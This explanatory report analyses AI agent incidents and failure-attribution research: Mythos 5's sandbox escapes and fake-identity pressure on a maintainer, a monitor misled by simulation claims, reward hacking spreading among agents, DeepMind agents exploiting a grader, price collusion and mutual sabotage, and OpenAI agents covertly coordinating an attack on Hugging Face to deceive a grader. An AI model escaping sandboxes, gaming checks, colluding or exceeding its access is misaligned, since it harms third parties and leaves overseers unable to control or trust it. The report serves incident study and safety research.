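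| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in coding jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the security exercise, but slightly worse than three of the older models. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have been unusually bad, and the figures don't show a steady improvement from one model to the next. The models rank differently on the coding jobs. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, although Anthropic's own figures put Sonnet 4.6 higher.

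Anthropic is cautious about these rates. The automated auditor that ran the exercise was trying to draw out misconduct, and nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use meets an impossible task with unclear limits. The newer models also did severe harm only after writing that they were in a simulation, which was true in this exercise. That makes their conduct easier to excuse than Mythos 5's conduct on the real internet, but a model that can't reliably tell a simulation from the real world shouldn't cause harm because it guesses that it is in a simulation.

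### Two causes and one company

The September assessment kept the first explanation alongside the second. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, published after the assessment, said the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". That is right about how the models got online, but it doesn't explain what they did once online.

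The choice of model affected how likely the break-in was. In replays of the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 every time. The comparison is rough because the other models were continuing a history they hadn't produced, and for only one turn. Still, it suggests that a different model in the same faulty environment would probably not have taken that step, so the break-in resulted from the interaction between the model and its environment.

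The model's reasoning could also have weakened a safeguard. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the transcripts, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Khursheed and colleagues had found a similar problem in a small model.

In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) takes the whole evaluation system as the unit of analysis, from task design to the response afterwards. Raftari compares Claude's incidents with one involving Google's Gemini, which also had unintended internet access in a test run by Irregular and entered three real organisations' systems. Google told reporters that Gemini stopped in all three cases. Raftari argues that, because Gemini stopped only after getting in, good behaviour of this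 kind can't replace a check on authority before the agent acts. A similar incident at a second developer supports the case for fixing the tests. If Google's brief account is accurate, the difference between Gemini's conduct and Claude's is a reason to keep examining the models as well.

The two explanations spread the blame differently. A fault in the set-up involves Irregular as well as Anthropic, while a fault in the model belongs to Anthropic alone, because Anthropic trained it. The change of verdict therefore moved blame towards the company that announced it. (In July, Anthropic had already said that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were entirely its own.)

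Anthropic also identified a decision that probably made the model worse. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure, and another version without them. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and its safety scores were only slightly lower. It now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers gave a broader set of these exercises to a checkpoint from partway through Mythos 5's training. The resulting model's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, was 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

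So even "the model did it" traces back to choices people made. But those choices were about training, and inspecting the test network would not have revealed them. If the developer and the operator had been unrelated companies, the same change of verdict would have moved the blame from one to the other, and each would have had a reason to prefer the explanation that blamed the other. Anthropic did not clear itself, although it does cite the incidents to support its view that AI development should be paced.

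### The same model with the internet deliberately open

Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a test where it was meant to have internet access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. The institute had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters.

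Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations across 10 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was among 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their combined 44 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

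In this case, the institute had opened the internet connection on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain the agents' behaviour. The set-up could still be a cause. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt prohibited the intended solution, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models to break rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

The institute hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, instructions which it says hadn't previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training. The test therefore relied on an assumption about the models' dispositions that was wrong for Mythos 5. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, and the institute also investigates alignment failures.

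### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic and the institute each published an analysis of the UK incident on 23 October. The institute's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes simulated versions of the original test. In these, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results, which is evidence against any explanation that depends only on how Anthropic trained one model.

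Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning contains the claim that the situation is simulated. Anthropic had, in effect, made the same correction to its own July account.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found that newer models behaved far better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute said it couldn't rule out that the newer models were being cautious because they recognised a test. Both explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about deployment. Better training should still help when a model thinks nobody is testing it, while caution that depends on recognising a test may not.

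A model can also behave worse because it suspects a test, as Gemini may have done in the sabotage scenario. In Anthropic's September re-enactment, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that their surroundings were simulated, and did less severe harm even when they reached that conclusion. This result counts somewhat against the institute's explanation, but it relies on what the models wrote about their situation, which is the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July.

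The experiment with extra training exercises supports Anthropic's explanation more directly, because both versions of the model came from the same checkpoint. But researchers measured the improvement in simulations too, so the extra training may also have made the model better at recognising an impossible task as a test. The latest results leave the question open because they also come from controlled tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape its sandbox.

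### The independent investigation

Most of the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which trained the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents. METR gets wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. The UK institute also planned to have METR review its own incident.

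METR doesn't appear to have published either investigation by early December 2026. Its two autumn reports on Anthropic cover other subjects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on the company's internal risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, which it had said it would lightly redact to protect the organisations affected. Outsiders can use the transcript to check Anthropic's reading of the model's reasoning, but they would also need access to the model to repeat the resampling experiments.

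## How failures of multi-agent systems are traced to models or to design

Anthropic could resample the Claude transcripts because each run involved a single model that it could run again. When several agents share a task, an investigator also has to work out which agent's mistake caused the failure, and whether a better model or a better division of labour would have prevented it. Researchers have mostly studied this using ordinary failures, such as wrong answers or buggy programs, which are much more common than break-ins.

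### A catalogue of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) catalogues failures found in over 150 transcripts from five multi-agent systems. The transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Annotators read them without a fixed list of problems to look for, noted what went wrong, and grouped their notes into types.

Three annotators then separately labelled the same five transcripts and barely agreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they rewrote the definitions, their kappa was 0.92 on five new transcripts and 0.84 on five more, which average to the 0.88 that the paper reports. It was 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to build the catalogue. OpenAI's o1 model, which agreed with the annotators at a kappa of 0.77, labelled the remaining transcripts.

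The final catalogue has 14 types of failure in three categories:

| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Repeating steps (17.1%), disobeying the task (11.0%), not knowing when to stop (9.8%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.9% | Acting against one's own reasoning (14.0%), not asking for clarification (11.7%), drifting off the task (7.2%) |
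| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%), checking too little (6.8%), checking wrongly (6.7%) |

"Misalignment" here means poor coordination between agents. The shares are approximate, and another diagram in the paper gives 37%, 31% and 31%, apparently from an earlier count.

The table does not show whether the model or the system's design is to blame for each failure. Disobeying the task counts as a specification issue, but Cemri and colleagues list the model's own limits among the possible causes, along with unclear prompts and badly designed workflows. When an agent reasons correctly and then does something else, that counts as a coordination failure, although an agent can do this on its own. The two types that most clearly require a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, add up to less than 2%.

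In one transcript, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent looked up the instructions, which said the username was a phone number. It tried the email address anyway and reported only that the credentials were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask for details. A more careful model in either role might have prevented the failure, and so might a rule that agents pass on the relevant instructions when they report an error.

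Cemri and colleagues got better evidence by changing a system's design while keeping its model, GPT-4o, fixed. The system, ChatDev, imitates a software company by giving agents different roles. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points. Separately, adding a check on whether the finished program met the overall goal raised the rate by 15.6 points.

Better design was therefore enough to prevent some failures, although ChatDev still failed on more than half of the tasks. A stronger model might have prevented the same failures, so the experiment doesn't rule out the model as a cause. Cemri and colleagues expect that better models alone won't be enough, partly because ChatDev built a word game with a fixed list of words even after the prompt explicitly prohibited one. But a weak model could also fail to follow such an instruction, so this case is little help in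 deciding whether the model or the design caused the failure.

Later work by Cemri, Pan and colleagues with IBM Research (2025) gives the model a larger role in failures. They applied the catalogue to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Transcripts from Gemini-3-Flash contained an average of 2.6 types of failure, while those from GPT-OSS-120B contained 5.3, often because one early mistake led to others. Much of their advice still concerns the scaffold. They recommend that ordinary code decide when a task is finished, using evidence such as a cleared alert, because models are unreliable at judging this.

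The original catalogue covers agents that share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that some failures between agents with separate owners and private information do not match any in that catalogue.

### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a test of methods for tracing failures in multi-agent systems. Given the log of a failed task, a method has to identify the responsible agent and the step at which that agent made the decisive error.

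Under the benchmark's definition, an agent's error at a given step is decisive if replacing that action with a correct one, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would turn the task's failure into a success. If a log contains several decisive errors, the failure is attributed by convention to the earliest. For example, if one agent copies the wrong figure at step 4 and another approves it at step 9, a correction at either step could have saved the task, but the failure is attributed only to the agent that copied the figure.

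The benchmark contains 184 logs from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. The labels are therefore careful judgements about what a correction would have done, and no experiment has confirmed them.

Automated methods did poorly. The best method for identifying the agent at fault gave GPT-4o the whole log at once and was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. The best method for identifying the step where the error occurred showed GPT-4o the log one step at a time and was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in identifying the step was close to zero. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, weren't consistently better.

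These methods can still show a developer where to look. On logs from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five agents, the whole-log method came within five steps of the labelled error 43% of the time. Across all these logs, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures.

Even a perfect score at naming the responsible agent would not show whether the model or the design was at fault. In the 126 automatically built systems, all the agents ran on GPT-4o, so an agent that was blamed had the same weights as the others. It may have had a worse role or worse tools, or it may have been given the step GPT-4o was most likely to fail. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats naming the responsible agent and identifying the mechanism of failure as separate tasks.

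### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the task

Some researchers have since tried to extract more from the logs. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) turns each log into a graph of what influenced what, and *StepFinder* (2026) trains a method on artificial failures whose causes are known. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) supplies full execution traces, which improve attribution. But *ReplayRCA* (October 2026) still described the step accuracies reported for Who&When as low.

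*ReplayRCA* keeps the task of finding the decisive step but scores a diagnosis by whether changing the named step changes the result, rather than by whether it matches the experts' label. As in Anthropic's resampling, the comparison is with reruns that keep the original action. If the task succeeds in 30% of reruns with the original action and 80% with the corrected one, the correction is credited with an increase of 50 percentage points. Looking only at the corrected reruns would credit it with all 80.

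This measures whether a repair works, which is slightly different from finding where the error began. In the example of the wrong figure, the error entered at step 4, but a correction at step 9 would still pass the test. That may be good enough for a developer who wants to prevent the next failure.

Some failures have several possible repairs, and some repairs require more than one change. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) searches for every smallest set of changes that would have rescued a run. By the stricter of two measures, changing one event at a time found all of these sets in none of 90 controlled cases, while changing a longer stretch of events found them all in 10%. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns individual steps and uses a method from game theory to divide credit among them when their effects depend on one another. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent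 Systems* (2026) handles the ambiguity by letting a benchmark include several expert views of the same failure.

A rerun can also help show whether the model or the scaffold caused a failure. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits the text that the scaffold gave an agent before a poor decision, for instance by restoring missing information. If the same model then decides correctly, the scaffold's handling of information was at least part of the cause. If it repeats the mistake with the right information, the model becomes a more likely explanation. The test is limited to one decision because later steps in a full rerun may change for unrelated reasons.

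*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should either rerun the agent from a saved point with that thing changed, or use a method whose accuracy others have checked with reruns. This standard is sensible but can be hard to meet. An outsider who uses a model through a company's servers may not be able to repeat its random choices exactly, and then has to compare many reruns instead. The investigator also has to restore files, databases and anything else the agents had changed. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats as a separate question whether a reconstructed situation is close enough to the original to analyse.

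### How errors grow in different teams

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied both the model and the team structure. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alone and in four kinds of team, on six sets of tasks that included web research, finance and programming. One model was unavailable for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same for every structure.

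| Structure | How it works | Tasks completed | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately and their outputs are joined | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns and checks the work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, with some direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

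The error amplification figures estimate, from the text the agents produce, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't measure how much more often teams fail. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification by itself didn't significantly predict how many tasks the teams completed.

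A coordinator doesn't always contain errors. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors spread fastest through teams where one agent passed messages to all the others, and more slowly through decentralised ones. A likely reason for the difference is that the coordinators in Kim's experiment checked the work before combining it, while one that simply forwards a mistake delivers it to everyone. *From Spark to Fire* models the early spread of an error with the condition

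βρ > δ

where β is the rate at which an agent passes an error to a neighbour, δ is the rate at which agents recover from errors, and ρ measures how closely connected the team is. A model that accepts its colleagues' claims too readily could raise β, while a designer who adds connections raises ρ. Because the two multiply, the harm from an extra connection depends on how credulous the agents are.

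How well a structure works also depends on the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams completed 63.1% of tasks and single agents 34.9%. On planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, centralised teams completed 28.2% and single agents 56.8%, because each step depended on the one before and dividing the work only added messages. An investigator would therefore be right to call the centralised design a cause of failure in Minecraft, but not in financial analysis.

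A stronger model does not always improve a team. On a web research benchmark, a centralised team of only stronger Claude models scored 0.32, while one with a weaker coordinator and strong workers scored 0.42. With OpenAI and Google models, however, mixing strong and weak models in centralised teams lowered performance. Advice to use a better model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model's role.

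Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict success rates. A version using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in combinations they had held back. Adding detailed measures of coordination and several interactions raised this only to 37.3%. But the full formula picked the best structure for a particular task in 87% of held-back cases, compared with 54% for a choice based on capability alone.

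### Why the blame may have no unique split

Suppose a company tests a strong and a weak model in a good and a bad design, and finds these failure rates:

| | Good design | Bad design |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 5% | 20% |
| Weak model | 15% | 60% |

The company has been using the weak model in the bad design. It wants to know how much of the 55-point excess, from 5% to 60%, is due to the model.

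One way to divide failures between the model and the design is to start from the best combination and switch to the worse model and the worse design one at a time. If the company switches the model first, failures rise from 5% to 15%, then to 60% when it switches the design, so 10 points are attributed to the model and 45 to the design. If it switches the design first, failures rise from 5% to 20%, then to 60% when it switches the model, so 15 points are attributed to the design and 40 to the model. The model's share is therefore 10 or 40 points, depending only on the order of the changes.

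The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders of adding the factors. It gives the model (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 points and the design (45 + 15) / 2 = 30 points.

Another way to describe the same figures is to separate the interaction effect. The weak model alone adds 10 points and the bad design alone adds 15, which leaves

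55 − 10 − 15 = 30 points

that appear only when the two occur together. The Shapley value divides these 30 points equally. That is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the data shows that half of the interaction belongs to the model.

The size of the interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in percentage points or in multiples. The weak model triples the failure rate in either design, and the bad design quadruples it with either model. Since 5% × 3 × 4 = 60%, there is no interaction in multiples. There is one in percentage points, and both descriptions are correct.

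The company doesn't need to settle this to decide what to do. Replacing the model would cut failures by 40 points, and replacing the design by 45. These add up to 85 points, more than the whole excess, because either change alone would prevent many of the same failures. A model developer and a scaffold developer could each truthfully blame the other's product for most of the failures.

The company can work this out only because it tested all four combinations of model and design. Its own logs would cover only the weak model in the bad design, so they wouldn't include the other three failure rates. To attribute a failure rate to the model or the design, an investigator has to change each one while keeping the other fixed. Each model has to be tested in both designs, because the effect of one factor can depend on the other.

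Such experiments can require many runs. With 100 independent runs of each combination, the margin of error on the 30-point interaction would be about 15 points in either direction. Zhu and Cai's formula for a configured system has four parts, so testing two versions of each would require 16 combinations, and the Shapley value would average over 24 orderings of the parts.

### The records an investigator needs

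After a real incident, an investigator can run these experiments only if someone has kept enough information to reconstruct what happened. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the possible causes into system factors (such as training and scaffolding), contextual factors (such as the task, the tools and misleading web pages) and cognitive errors (such as overlooking a message). They use "cognitive" only for visible faults in an agent's behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

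Their system factors combine the model with much of its scaffold, so a finding that the cause was "systemic" wouldn't show which of the two to change. The records they ask for are more helpful:

| Records | What they can help an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Activity logs, with the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffold, including written reasoning | Whether the agent received the relevant information, and where it was lost or altered |
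| System documentation and access, including exact versions, settings and a history of changes | Whether a recent change introduced the fault, and whether it recurs in a rerun |
| Tool information, including permissions, errors and the tool's state before and after | Whether the agent misused a working tool or relied on a faulty one |

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for more detailed incident information with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft then fixed. A malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The scaffold hadn't filtered out the email or blocked the disclosure. The model may have mistaken the email's instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as someone else's and followed them anyway. The two errors would need different fixes, but the public advisories left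 out the reasoning, intermediate prompts and design details that might distinguish them.

Complete activity logs can also omit relevant facts. A browser agent's log, for example, may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Public databases of AI incidents contain even less information, because they rely mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions.

Detailed logs contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep them for a limited period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. In 2025, Anthropic kept logs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Short retention is a particular problem for agents with memory, because a harmful note they save can outlast the log of the conversation that produced it.

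The model may also become unavailable. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have access to the same version involved in the incident, but developers regularly retire old versions. Kim and colleagues' results lack Claude Sonnet 3.7 on two of their six sets of tasks because Anthropic withdrew the model in February 2026, before they could finish testing it.

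## How agents lead one another into misconduct

When two agents in a team cheat, one may have copied the other, or both may have done what their shared model tends to do in that situation. The logs can look the same either way. To tell which happened, an experimenter has to control what each agent sees of the others' work.

### Copying a cheat that passed

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents (counting an agent once for each round it worked). Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. The study counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

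OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put it in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

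This comparison could exaggerate the effect, since accepted cheats may have been more common on problems where cheating was easy. Vaid therefore planted the cheats in later experiments. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated for each number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

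Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. The model therefore matters a great deal, but resistance to cheating doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of one developer's models. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The label may act as permission, or the cheat may simply show the agent how to pass a test that honest code fails. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which supports the second. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too.

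Neither explanation requires a second agent. A lone agent with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 runs once it was told in its prompt that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which probably explains Luna's high starting rate in the table. When the cheat was recorded as Luna's own earlier attempt, Luna copied it in 72 of 84 runs, compared with 84 of 84 when it was recorded as a teammate's.

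Most of the effect therefore comes from the text an agent reads, whoever wrote it. Vaid concludes that safety tests should let agents see other agents' graded work. A developer could run such a test with a single agent and a planted record, as Vaid did in most of the experiments. A live group adds a source for the first instances of cheating and a way for them to spread.

### Networks and warnings

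Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating by one agent would spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating by a planted agent doesn't always spread.

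Warnings helped if they came early. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12% instead of reaching 30%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated if it was already marked as accepted in the record.

Cheating also carried over to new problems, though mainly within one conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% of the time for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. All the experiments on networks, warnings and new problems used Luna, except one that tested early warnings on other models, so it isn't clear how well these results apply to other models.

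### One hundred agents and a flawed grader

Google DeepMind observed cheating that nobody had planted. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in a formal language that a computer can check. The agents could talk on a bulletin board and in private messages. The system added every proof that the grading program accepted to a shared library.

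The agents solved 37 problems honestly in about an hour. Then one agent got stuck and found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off an unproved conjecture as proved. Its false proofs went into the library, where other agents looking for good techniques learned the trick from them. Within half an hour, the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems.

Nine per cent of the agents used the flaw without hesitation, and another 5% refused at first but later used it. A further 24% protested by warning others, filing complaints or boycotting the exercise. The remaining 62% never noticed the flaw. Of the 38 agents that noticed, 14 (about 37%) cheated. That is a better measure of how tempting the flaw was than the 14% in the headline.

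All 100 agents had the same weights, so the model alone can't explain why some cheated and others protested. The agents had different mathematical personas and had seen different things by the time they chose. The rules of the exercise also encouraged cheating. Their prompt included a warning that the system would detect any cheating and reject the work, but agents could see that it didn't, and one concluded that the threat was a bluff. Once an agent's proof was accepted, that problem was closed to everyone else, so honest agents had fewer problems left the longer they held out.

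The DeepMind researchers don't think fixing the grader is enough, because agents will keep finding new flaws. They point out that the library that spread the trick also let honest agents discover it. But the protesters' formal complaints went to an address nobody was reading during the run.

### Copies that err alike, collude and fight

Agents can misbehave together without copying one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents with the same model and similar prompts often make the same choice independently. In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Bad decisions can coincide in the same way (the common-cause problem described earlier), and an observer could mistake this for agents copying one another.

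Agents can collude without private messages. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings, so cutting off communication would not have restored competition.

In another experiment, Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program on a shared machine, but told each to use a different programming language and didn't mention the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. This sabotage required more than one agent, and the conflict came from the contradictory instructions people had given them.

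How the fight ended depended on the model. Across 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98%, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. But Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly in Anthropic's security tests, and Anthropic notes that its strongest models often locked their rivals out before making peace.

Training agents to be more suspicious of one another wouldn't solve all of this. Anthropic tested agents' ability to spot a lying informant, and newer models did better. It also tested groups of four agents in which each member held a fact the others lacked, and the group had to share and believe those facts to make the right decision. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36%. A group that discounts a lone dissenter would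 also discount a lone agent warning about cheating.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and switched off safeguards that protect its released products. Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no internet access but could fetch software packages from a shared internal server.

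OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to May, when agents in training runs began leaving one another notes on that server. In late June, agents took control of it, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the notes, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents set up a new message board.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used the board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

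Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the grader worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

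The agents used login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. A week later, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents. These correspond to the system, the model and the group. As with the weak model in the bad design, there may be no unique way to divide the blame among them, but we can weigh the evidence for each.

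### What training had rewarded

The strongest evidence about the model comes from OpenAI's review of its earlier training. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, got into where the original was stored and copied it. The agent earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems both rose during the training runs that contributed to the incident.

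The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level in the run that OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as passing other agents data they weren't meant to have, increased sharply. OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of training in which agents used an official tool to work together. So the agents had learned to cheat, and to contact one another without permission, before the July tests began.

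About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show which model's agents attacked at a higher rate, because that depends on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model, and neither report gives those numbers. Of 700 attackers, 95% is 665 agents, which leaves 35 for Sol. The research model's rate would be 19 times higher if OpenAI launched equal numbers of agents on the two models, but the rates would be the same if it launched 19 times as many on the research model.

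The transcripts allow a rougher comparison among agents that reached the board. Wijk and colleagues received 1,196 transcripts that matched a search for use of the board, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol. On these figures, about 62% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of Sol's. The difference suggests that the model mattered even after an agent had found the others. But the 95% figure is approximate, and agents on the two models may have had different amounts of time or joined at different stages.

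On 19 July, agents running on a third model, also internal but with different later training, found stolen keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the server. They used these to regain control of the server. Replacing the research model would therefore not have made that environment safe.

### Impossible tasks and missing safeguards

The environment gave agents a reason to look for a way out. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

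(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is good evidence that hopeless tasks drove agents to the board, but it doesn't rule out the model as a contributing cause. An agent can instead report that its task is impossible, as Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and were more likely to use the board when allowed to reason for longer. The unsolved tasks had this effect on models that training had made persistent.

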